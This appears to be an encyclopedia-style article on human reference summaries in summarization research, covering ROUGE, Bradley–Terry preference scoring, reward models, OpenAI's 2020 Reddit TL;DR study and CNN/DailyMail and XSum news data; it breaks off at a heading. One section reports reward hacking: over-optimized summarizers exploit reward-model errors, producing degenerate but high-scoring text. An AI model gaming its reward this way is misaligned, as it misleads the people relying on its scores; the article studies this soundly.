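# When raters prefer model summaries to the human references used to judge them

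## What human references are and what they are used for

In automatic summarization, a computer program writes a short version of a longer text. Researchers usually work with datasets that pair each source text with a summary written by a person, called the reference. The reference serves as the standard for its text. Programs learn to imitate it, automatic scores measure how close a program's output comes to it, and people compare the two side by side. Using references this way makes sense as long as people write better summaries than programs do. From 2020 on, several studies found that raters preferred the program's summary, which casts doubt on some uses of references but leaves others largely unaffected.

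In a post on the forum site Reddit, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but no actual dating happened. He met his date at a festival, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach. He is really nervous and excited, and he wants tips. Many Reddit users add a short summary of their own post under the label "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". His begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and what to do. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used summaries like this one as references in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project at the AI company OpenAI. Next to his summary they print one by a model they had trained on human preferences: "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips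 and a remark that the writer is a bit nervous and excited.

The model's summary is arguably the better guide to the post. The poster's line omits the fact that he has never been on a date, and a stranger could easily take it to mean that he has just come out of a long relationship. But the model changed "really nervous" to "a bit nervous". One example proves nothing, and Stiennon and colleagues chose this one because it is short. The poster's line became the reference because he happened to write it and the compilers of the dataset stored it with the post. It is a standard only because researchers use it as one. They use it for four purposes, which require different assumptions about how good it is.

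### The four jobs

References are used as targets for imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model that can already handle general text learns a particular task from worked examples. It receives the post, and training adjusts it to give the reference a higher probability, word by word. This assumes that the reference is worth copying, flaws included. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the procedure does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and it pushes the model towards the dataset's bad summaries as well as the good ones. The references have to contain something that the model cannot yet do, or it would have nothing to learn from them, but the trained model can still end up better than its examples. Raters in the same project gave higher marks to summaries from T5, an earlier language model fine-tuned on news summaries, than to the news references.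 A model that always chooses the most likely wording probably reproduces few of the lapses of individual writers. This one also copied heavily from the articles, which probably helped its accuracy.

References also work as an answer key. ROUGE, the most popular reference-based metric, scores a computer's summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with summaries by people, which Chin-Yew Lin called "ideal" in *ROUGE* (2004). A survey in *References Matter* (2025) found the metric in 79% of recent conference papers on summarization. This use relies most heavily on the quality of the reference, because a perfect score goes to an exact copy. A summary that improves on the reference scores lower than one that repeats it, so ROUGE can't be used to show that a model has become better than its references.

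Even excellent references are a problem for metrics like ROUGE that compare wording, because two good writers rarely choose the same words. *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same text against each other and reports average ROUGE scores between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. With a single reference per text, which is what most datasets provide, swapping one human summary for another was likely to change which system looked better. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their raters less often as their models improved. It agreed about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained on preferences.

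When the reference serves as an opponent, human raters compare it with the model's summary, and the model's reference win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In the Reddit study, a model trained on preferences won 61%, while a model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, won 43%. The win rate is valid even if the reference is worse than the model, but beating a weak reference is less interesting, and readers who don't know how weak it was will misjudge what the model has achieved.

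The last use of human references is as anchors, which are fixed items or opponents that raters judge repeatedly so that results from different models, raters or dates can go on one scale. Stiennon and colleagues used their references this way twice. They used them to set the zero of their reward scale (discussed below). They also included comparisons between references and the output of an imitation-trained model in most batches of rating work, reasoning that a shift in the results would suggest a shift in the raters' criteria. An anchor doesn't need to be good, just as sea level works as a zero for heights even though most land lies above it. It does need to stay the same, and an anchor used as an opponent should also win sometimes, because comparisons with an opponent that nearly always loses are a poor way to distinguish strong models.

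Once raters prefer a model's summaries to the human references, the references are no longer a reliable standard for scoring those summaries, and their value as training examples becomes doubtful. They can still serve, at least for a while, as a baseline in head-to-head comparisons and as a fixed point for comparing different models.

### How raters judge

Raters either compare two summaries or grade each one separately. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads the source and two summaries and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make this comparison on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. They also had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the source post, which reveals ambiguities that someone who had just read the post would miss. In grading, a rater gives each summary a separate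 score, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7.

With either method, the researcher can ask for one overall verdict or for separate verdicts on several qualities. An overall judgment of which output is better is called a holistic preference. The instructions for the Reddit comparisons list six things to consider, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post and ending with its style. Items near the top should get more weight, but there are no hard rules for trading one off against another. Each overall verdict therefore depends on the rater's own weighting, which nobody records. The same project also collected grades from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any statement that the post did not support, however small, could get at most a 5 for accuracy.

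Raters who fill in a detailed form before giving an overall verdict may adjust that verdict to fit the form. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, describes a simple remedy. Raters listen to two recordings and make an overall choice, which the software locks before showing questions about six separate qualities.

Grading each quality separately can considerably change how human and model summaries compare. In *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics graded nine anonymous summaries of each of 48 documents, five written by people and four by language models. The models mostly got higher marks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.54 for the people. On consistency with the source, however, Claude and the people tied at 4.48, and the small open model Llama 3 averaged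 4.14. The students also named the best and worst summary of each document. They named any given human summary best 9% of the time, slightly below the one in nine expected by chance, but they also named it worst less often than the summaries of three of the four models. The gaps are small and there were only three raters, but "the models scored higher" would be a poor description of the results on accuracy.

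Grades have a weakness of their own, which is that people use the scale differently. In a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the average grade that a rater gave on a five-point scale ran from 2.30 for one rater to 3.65 for another. Some raters gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and some in 81%. Raters agreed better when they chose between pairs, although even there some called a tie a quarter of the time and others never did. What a plain choice leaves out is the level of quality: a rater who faces two bad summaries still has to pick one of them. (The speech study gets around this by offering "Both Good" and "Both Bad" as answers.)

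### From choices to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a practical reason for collecting choices at all: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A pile of choices is not yet a scale, however. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a quality score s and supposes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

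P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Solving for the difference gives sA − sB = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the win rate. The 61% from the Reddit study therefore puts the model trained on preferences ln(0.61 / 0.39), or about 0.45, above the references. The larger model, with its 43%, is 0.28 below them. With the references as an anchor, the formula can compare the two models without using any direct comparisons between them. It puts them 0.73 apart and predicts that the smaller one would win about 67% of direct comparisons. This prediction assumes that a single number per model captures everything raters care about. It could fail if, for example, raters reward a model for its coverage when comparing it with a terse reference but for something else when comparing it with another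 model.

A reward model applies the same formula to individual texts. To build one, researchers replace the final layer of a language model, which normally produces words, with one that produces a single number. Given a post and a summary, the model outputs the summary's score. For each recorded choice, training computes the probability P that the current scores give to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −ln P. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen summary scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. A reward model trained on data of this kind can score summaries that no rater has read, and reinforcement learning can then tune a summarizer to write summaries that score well.

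The procedure lets the summarizer depart from the references, because its reward depends on the reward model's score rather than on resemblance to what a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the version trained by imitation, because a reward model only approximates what people prefer. When they optimized too hard against their reward model, the summaries got worse.

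The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, as a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Since raters only compare summaries of the same post, adding a different constant for each post would fit the data equally well. The zero point (the output, or set of outputs, whose average score counts as 0) therefore has to be chosen. Stiennon and colleagues chose the references and shifted the finished scores so that the references averaged 0. A positive score then means that a summary is better than the average reference, by the reward model's estimate, but it doesn't show whether the average reference is any good.

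### Three claims that sound alike

A reference win rate above 50% supports only the claim that the model beats the references in this dataset, with these raters and these instructions. Readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the model beats a competent writer, or even the best summary a person could write.

Comparing the model with competent writers would require hiring some and giving them the same source texts and length limit as the model, along with the raters' definition of a good summary. The young man with the beach date wrote under none of these conditions. He was writing for forum readers who could see his whole post, whereas the project's raters judged how well a summary serves someone who can read nothing else. The gap between reference summaries and competent writing is clearer in news, where the same raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference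 summary. Few people would conclude from this that copying three sentences produces a better summary than a competent journalist could write.

The best summary a person could write is harder to define, because it depends on the writer's expertise and how much time they have to write and revise. In its account of the Reddit project, OpenAI wrote that its models outperformed the references but had "likely not reached human-level performance", because the references were not of the highest possible quality.

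A model that loses to the human references on some criterion has not surpassed the best that people can do on it, whereas a model that beats them may still lose to a careful writer. Losses are therefore more informative than wins, which gives some weight to a recent result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five recent language models on five datasets. Human references kept an advantage in informativeness and in faithfulness (saying only what the source supports), while the models' appeal lay mainly in coherence and fluency. If the result holds up, those models are still short of the best human work on informativeness and faithfulness, even if raters usually prefer their summaries overall.

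## Reddit posts: the 2020 study in which raters preferred the model

Earlier models had not outperformed Reddit users' own summaries. Stiennon and colleagues note that the developers of PEGASUS, a summarization model with about 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reported that human judges rated its output below the posters' TL;DRs. OpenAI had also trained a model on human preferences once before, in 2019, but the raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered average, and they favored text copied from the source, so the model mostly copied. For the 2020 study, the team used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and worked much harder to agree with its raters on what makes a good summary.

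### The posts and their summaries

The team started with about three million Reddit posts with TL;DRs. It removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, along with comments, updates to earlier posts, posts on subjects such as suicide, posts from forums that a general reader might not understand, and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That left 287,790 posts. The team then removed those whose summaries were profane or outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts and their references. It held back about 5% of these from training.

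The length limits were meant to make comparisons fairer, but they also raised the quality of the references, because summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. The finished reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 below the ones that were kept. That gap would give the kept summaries a win rate of at least 62% if the two groups could be compared on the same post. Raters therefore compared the models' summaries with the better ones that posters had written.

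The posts cover a fairly narrow range of subjects. More than half come from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds concern relationships in some way. Many end by asking for advice, and under the raters' instructions, good coverage included repeating that request in the summary. A model could do well on much of this dataset by learning to state who did what to whom and then ask what to do about it.

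### From comparisons to a summarizer

The team worked in a loop. It sampled summaries from its current models, added the posters' references, and sent pairs to the raters. It then trained a reward model on the raters' choices and used reinforcement learning to tune a summarizer against that reward model. The next batch included the new summarizer's output. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and picked whatever seemed best at the time.

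References were a large part of the reward model's training data. The first of four successive versions learned from 10,790 comparisons, half of which included a reference. By the end there were about 64,700 comparisons, and about 28,200 of them (44%) included a reference. Three quarters of those compared the reference with a summary from a model trained only by imitation. In the last round, the share of new comparisons that included a reference fell to about a quarter, while about half compared two summaries from the same preference-trained model. This shift makes sense because a reward model that guides a good summarizer has to tell good summaries apart.

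Reinforcement learning itself needs no references, so the team could use posts whose TL;DRs had failed the filters. The summarizer writes a summary and receives a reward R:

R = r − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the summarizer now gives to this summary, and p_old is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave it. The second term is the penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model, and β sets its strength. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05 and the logarithm averaged 14, so the penalty averaged 0.7 points. At that average, the summarizer gave a typical summary about a million times the probability that the imitation-trained model did. Over a summary of 48 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.3 per token. Training took a million summaries and, for the larger model, about 320 days of computing on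 a single graphics processor.

### What the raters preferred

The larger preference-trained model beat the references in 70% of comparisons, according to OpenAI, compared with 61% for the smaller one.

Part of that lead came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models duly learned to write up to the limit. To estimate how they would have done at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to the comparisons, which amounts to adding one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

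ln(P / (1 − P)) = sA − sB + c · ln(LA / LB)

P is the chance that A beats B, LA and LB are the lengths of the two summaries, and c measures how much length helps. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and only the difference in quality remains. The correction lowers the larger model's win rate from 70% to about 65%. Its lead on the quality scale drops from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of its advantage over the references.

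It is hard to say whether this correction goes too far or not far enough. Twenty extra tokens that add an important fact make a summary better, but the regression can't distinguish them from padding. Training also encouraged length regardless of what readers wanted, because the summarizer was trained to score well on a reward model that overvalued length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, raters preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

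The separate grades showed a wider gap than the win rates. Raters gave the larger model's summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size. The preference-trained models improved on the imitation-trained ones in every respect the raters graded, especially coverage, which was closely correlated with the overall grade.

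Raters who give a single overall preference can favor a summary that covers more of a post even if it contains a mistake. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One model summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says, and that she doubted her bridal party could get things done. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the broader, inaccurate summary and three chose the narrower, accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case because it shows the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur.

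The models also didn't outscore the reference on every post. In a post about a forgotten work schedule, a young woman worries about facing a boss who likes her employees to be scared of her. Her own summary, the reference, mentions the "scary/intimidating" boss and got a 6. Both preference-trained models left out the intimidation, and each got a 5. For a post about a boyfriend who plays video games all weekend, the reference and all the trained models got a 7.

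### Using the references to catch bad scores

A summarizer trained against a reward model for long enough will learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and some of those mistakes were easy to trigger. The team took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually want advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times out of three, and the larger one about one time in four.

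To see how much damage such errors could do, the team trained a series of summarizers against an earlier reward model, gradually weakening the penalty for straying, and had raters compare each one's summaries with the references. The summaries improved with light training, but with more training, raters' preference for them fell while the reward model still predicted high win rates. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. One of the over-trained models summarized the question of a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It used the same misspelled phrase, "stubbornly postponees", for an office worker's complaint about a colleague who watched Netflix all day. The logarithm in the penalty was about 250 for this model and 14 for the final model.

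The references were useful because training couldn't change them. The team compared every summarizer in the series with the same references, so a falling win rate had to come from the summaries (or from the raters, whom the team was checking separately). Comparing each summarizer only with the previous one would have shown whether that step helped, but finding the overall change would have required adding up the steps.

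ROUGE did much worse at following the models' progress. Its fall to chance-level agreement with raters looks worse than it was, though, because the raters also found the later comparisons harder. They were always choosing between two summaries by the same model, and two summaries by a good model are often about equally good. The appendix to Stiennon and colleagues gives the agreement rates for the 6.7-billion-parameter models:

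| How often a rater's choice matched | Pairs from the imitation-trained model | Pairs from the preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| another rater's choice | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| the larger reward model's choice | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| the summary with the higher ROUGE score | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Agreement between raters fell by about half, from about 21 points above chance to about 10 (the second figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way). ROUGE fell from 7 points above chance to chance level. Harder comparisons therefore explain some of ROUGE's decline, but probably not all of it. Even on the weaker model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than always picking the longer one, which requires no reference.

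One of the four anonymous reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained that *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) had not tested whether training towards ROUGE would work just as well, and pointed out that the models had good ROUGE scores as well as good human ratings. The published paper includes a simpler version of this test. The team drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from an imitation-trained model and kept the one that scored highest, either on ROUGE or on a reward model. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE. Raters also clearly preferred the preference-trained models' summaries of Reddit posts, although these scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation-trained models' summaries.

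### Training raters without an answer key

The team checked raters against its own judgments of which summary was better. Counting how often each rater picked the reference would have been simpler, but in this study it would have lowered the scores of raters who noticed that the model's summary was better.

The researchers made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few hired raters before writing instructions. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so that nobody earned more by rushing. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep those who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. During the main work, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the team could measure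 agreement between raters. The researchers also answered some of the questions themselves from time to time, held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the weakest raters.

On the main evaluation, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time (±3 points) and with each other 73% of the time (±2 points). The researchers did no better among themselves: on pairs from the smaller imitation-trained model, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, while raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, on pairs from a single preference-trained model, and reached 80 to 85% on comparisons between a reference and a deliberately random sample from an imitation-trained model. It rose to about 95% when the researchers had discussed a comparison with each other. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably due to oversights that discussion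 corrected, though some researchers may simply have given way to their colleagues.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison. Taking the majority of three raters would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the cost. They also found that removing uncertain judgments, or judgments from the raters who agreed least with the researchers, did not improve the reward model.

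Noise of this kind pulls win rates towards 50%. To estimate roughly by how much, suppose that every pair has a better summary and that each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives q ≈ 0.84. If the model's summary is better in a share p of pairs, its win rate will be 0.84p + 0.16(1 − p). A win rate of 70% then corresponds to p ≈ 0.80, and the length-corrected 65% to p ≈ 0.72. These assumptions are crude, since some pairs have no better summary and some disagreements are a matter of taste. Still, careless rating can't explain why the model won and, if anything, made its lead look smaller.

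Comparing raters' judgments with the researchers' own can show that raters applied the criteria they were given, but not that the criteria were right. Stiennon and colleagues defended the approach for summaries, where they thought it fairly straightforward to decide what is good. They warned against using researchers' labels as a gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

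### Casual writers as a stand-in for people

These results don't show that by 2020 a model summarized Reddit posts better than people do. The main reason is that the posters wrote the human summaries for other Reddit users, who know the forum's habits, while the raters were contractors who needed a table translating Reddit slang into ordinary English.

The grading rules penalized posters for drawing on things they knew but hadn't put in their posts. An 18-year-old wrote about a girl he had taken out several times during exams, and his summary said, "Feelings were obviously mutual." He was there and may well have been right, but his post doesn't establish it. The rules lower the accuracy score for any statement that goes beyond the post, even a true one. The rater gave his summary a 4 for accuracy and a 6 overall, and gave both preference-trained models' summaries a 7 for everything. The rule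 is reasonable for models, which have no other source of information. When a writer summarizes his own life, though, the score measures whether the post supports the summary, which is a little different from whether the summary is accurate.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers, in passing, called references such as TL;DRs "usually noisy". The TL;DRs varied a great deal in quality, and raters gave nearly a quarter of them a perfect grade. Beating the average poster is little evidence that the model could match those summaries.

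Still, these references were good enough to beat some other summaries. On a similar set of posts, the posters' summaries beat those from PEGASUS and from an imitation-trained model with about 13 billion parameters. Copying a post's title or opening sentences also did badly. Something in the preference training made the difference, which is what Stiennon and colleagues mainly set out to show.

The model may also have had an advantage because, as far as the paper shows, the raters who judged the final models came from the same pool as those whose choices were used to train them. The model had learned from tens of thousands of examples of what these raters liked, which the posters never saw. The grades fit this account, since imitation brought a model about level with the posters and training on the raters' preferences then more than doubled its share of perfect grades. They fit real improvement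 just as well, because learning what readers want is a large part of learning to write. But a person who received the raters' instructions and some feedback on a few dozen attempts would probably improve as well. It would have helped to have a new group of raters judge the summaries, ideally people who had never seen the instructions.

OpenAI does offer one comparison with the best posters. In the experiment on over-training, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as a reference at the 99th percentile. However, the prediction comes from the reward model used to train the summarizer, and the same experiment showed that such predictions run too high. The win rates don't fit it either. If a model's summary were better than 99% of the references, raters with the accuracy estimated above would prefer it about 83% of the time, but they preferred even the larger final model only 70%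 of the time.

The study had no group of people trying to write good summaries by the raters' definition. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, mostly in relation to training. Collecting preferences took thousands of hours of raters' time, and a fair test of the method would have put a similar amount of time into writing good examples for a model to imitate. They judged this too expensive. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from learning from preferences and how much would have come from better examples alone. Comparing the model's summaries with even a few hundred such examples would have revealed more about how well people can summarize than all the TL;DRs in the dataset. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers asked for this comparison; they wanted comparisons with other models, more analysis and a clearer layout.

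One small experiment suggests how the careful writers might have done. The team asked raters to improve existing summaries, some by posters and some by imitation-trained models, with as few changes as possible. Other raters, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84% of the time. People who knew the criteria could evidently improve such summaries with small edits. The team did not report a comparison between the edited versions and the preference-trained model's summaries.

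## News articles: weak references and newly commissioned ones

By 2022, the references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum, two of the most widely used news datasets, scored lower than summaries from most of the models tested alongside them. The existing references had become nearly useless as a measure of human writing, so researchers hired people to write good summaries of news articles and had raters compare these with a model's.

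### Bullet points and opening sentences

A model that learns by imitation needs many examples. CNN/DailyMail, a 2015 dataset, pairs about 311,000 news articles with reference summaries. Articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites come with a few bullet-point highlights, which the dataset's creators used as the references. Commissioning that many summaries would cost over $1.2 million at the $4 each that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) later paid freelance writers for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*.

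XSum, from 2018, consists of BBC articles, which open with a sentence or so in bold. The dataset uses this opening as the reference and the rest of the article as the text a model has to summarize.

Nobody wrote these texts to replace the article. Readers of a news site see the highlights together with the headline, but the dataset leaves the headline out. A BBC opening sentence introduces a story and may contain facts that the rest never repeats. Once that sentence is removed, the remaining text may not support it, even if it is accurate.

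*Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) gives an example from CNN/DailyMail, an article about the Brazilian supermodel Alessandra Ambrosio advertising an online fashion shop. The reference starts "Mother-of-two, 34, snapped up to front Dafiti's AW15 campaign" and mentions her place on a list of top-earning models, but never names her. Readers of the website would probably have seen her name in the headline.

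### Losing to the first three sentences

OpenAI's raters, who had judged the Reddit summaries, also graded news summaries from 1 to 7. The CNN/DailyMail references averaged 5.54, lower than the 6.23 for an article's first three sentences, copied verbatim.

Much of this gap came from length, because the three sentences were about 50% longer than the references. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, so length explains about 80% of their lead. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, found the same taste for length when they reanalyzed these grades. They had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, label the features of each summary, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which the features competed instead of the summaries. Long summaries that covered much of the article did well for news, and length mattered less for Reddit posts. (The method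 assumes that every feature of the preferred summary beat every feature of the other one, which is a strong assumption.)

Even a tie would have been a problem for the dataset because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, a model that imitated the references perfectly would then be no better than a program that copied the top of the article.

They were surprised enough to check 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, while only seven favored the reference by a similar margin. Of those 20 references, 13 left out one of the article's key points and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers thought the raters' explanations made sense. They had even asked raters to pay less attention to how smoothly the sentences flowed, to avoid penalizing the references for having started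 out as bullet points.

In 2020, some but not all models beat these references. The fine-tuned T5 model averaged 5.92 with summaries almost exactly as long as the references. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, also fine-tuned on the news references, averaged 5.40. The model trained on preferences about Reddit posts, which had never trained on news summaries, averaged 5.25 with summaries little more than half as long as the references.

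The study with the supermodel example tested BART, another pretrained language model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. A hundred people with US bachelor's degrees each graded the summaries of five articles, 50 articles in all, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers dropped the six fastest raters, who had spent less than about six and a half minutes on their five articles. BART's summaries averaged 3.39 for readability, and the references averaged 3.05. For relevance, which in this study included accuracy, the averages were 3.12 and 2.68. BART's lead was marginal for creativity, meaning the use of the writer's own words (2.80 against 2.70).

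Unlike the imitation-trained models on Reddit, BART and T5 did better than the kind of references they were trained on. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* attributes BART's success partly to its language pretraining and partly to the poor quality of the references. A model that already writes complete, connected sentences can learn from the highlights which facts matter without also learning to write in fragments.

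### Ten language models

Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models, along with two summarizers fine-tuned on the references, on 100 articles from each dataset. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each summary. They answered yes or no to whether it was faithful to the article, and graded its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, the table below gives the average answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

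The best model was Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with instruction tuning (further training on many tasks phrased as written instructions). It received the article and a request to summarize it in three sentences, or one for XSum.

| | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | coherence | relevance | XSum: faithfulness | coherence | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
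| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the references | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning, no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The two sets of references are weak in different ways. The CNN/DailyMail references are mostly accurate but hard to follow, as one would expect of bullet points run together. The XSum references read well, since a BBC journalist wrote each one as a sentence, but raters found them faithful only 37% of the time. The raters apparently checked them against articles from which that sentence had been removed, so the low score doesn't mean the BBC got its facts wrong. Similarly, the Reddit poster's summary was marked down for including things he knew but had left out of his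 post.

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, often did not follow the request at all when given no examples. An instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters scored higher than GPT-3 on CNN/DailyMail, with 4.02 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance.

### Damage to prompts and training

References can be used for fine-tuning or as examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Zhang and colleagues put five articles with their references before the one they wanted summarized. On XSum, this cut Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77 but raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83. Its relevance barely changed. The model had picked up the BBC style, including statements that the article didn't support. This was probably because several of the example summaries contained facts from a sentence missing from the article,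 and nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence had existed. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were mostly faithful, five examples changed the model's faithfulness by only 0.01.

Models not trained to follow instructions gained a lot from the same examples. On XSum, GPT-3's coherence rose from 2.78 to 4.69 and its relevance from 3.52 to 4.03, but its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.69. It evidently learned from the references how to write a summary, but also that summaries may include unsupported facts.

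Fine-tuning did even more damage. PEGASUS's summaries were faithful 97% of the time when it was trained on CNN/DailyMail and 57% of the time when it was trained on XSum. XSum also requires more rewording, which gives any model more chances to make mistakes. But Instruct Davinci's XSum summaries were faithful 97% of the time without examples, so the task itself can't explain most of the drop.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave complete BBC articles to BRIO, an XSum-trained summarizer whose training articles all lacked their first sentence. For around 30% of the complete articles, BRIO produced very poor output, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus" for a story about a delayed school building project. They replaced these failures by hand, either choosing another of BRIO's candidate summaries or deleting the article's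 first sentence and running BRIO again.

Even with this help, BRIO did badly. Goyal and colleagues took 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles published in 2022, too recent for the models to have seen in training. For each article, three readers chose the best and worst of three summaries: one by BRIO, one by an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, and one by T0, which had trained on many tasks, including these two datasets. The readers had no definition of quality to follow and only imagined which summary they would want to see while browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. BRIO's was the worst for 56% of the BBC articles, and readers often commented that it was misleading or wrong.

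The three readers did not agree very closely. GPT-3's summary was their unanimous choice for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3 wrote longer sentences than the other two systems, so its summaries were often longer, which may have helped it.

This comparison tested whether imitating the references was still a good way to build a summarizer. It included no human summaries, so it doesn't directly show whether GPT-3 wrote better than people. Goyal and colleagues concluded that XSum was largely unsuitable for training models meant for real use, though they thought a model fine-tuned on a large set of good summaries might still beat GPT-3.

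### Damage to metrics

GPT-3 scored lowest of these systems on ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues scored summaries of 500 older articles from each dataset with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-3 got 20.6 points on XSum, compared with 41.0 for BRIO, and 24.7 on the CNN articles, compared with 31.4 for BRIO. Earlier research had suggested that small differences in ROUGE were unreliable but that differences of about five points or more reflected people's preferences. Both gaps here were larger than five points, but they ran opposite to people's preferences.

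T0's scores suggest that ROUGE was largely measuring how familiar a model was with the style of the references. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three datasets whose references it had trained on, but lost narrowly on a fourth, Newsroom, which it hadn't seen.

Goyal and colleagues also tried metrics that compare a summary only with its article, not with a reference, but none ranked the three systems as readers had. Several scored GPT-3's summaries low for accuracy, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in them. Some of these metrics had been trained to recognize accurate summaries using the references in the standard datasets.

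Zhang and colleagues measured the damage with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same systems. For every pair of systems, one checks whether the metric and the raters put the same one ahead. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with rated relevance, which means that it agreed with raters on about 86% of pairs. On XSum, its tau with faithfulness was −0.27, so it agreed on little more than a third. Anyone who used it to choose the more faithful of two XSum systems would have done better to toss a coin.

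All five reported metrics correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum, including newer ones that compare meanings instead of exact words. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.71 with coherence, a quality on which the XSum references are strong. The metrics generally worked best on qualities that the references had, as one would expect of scores that measure similarity to them.

Weak references also rule out an inexpensive way of collecting preference data, which is to pair each reference with a model's output and assume the reference is better. Hu and colleagues considered this method for their own study but rejected the assumption, citing the results of Zhang and colleagues.

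### Hiring writers

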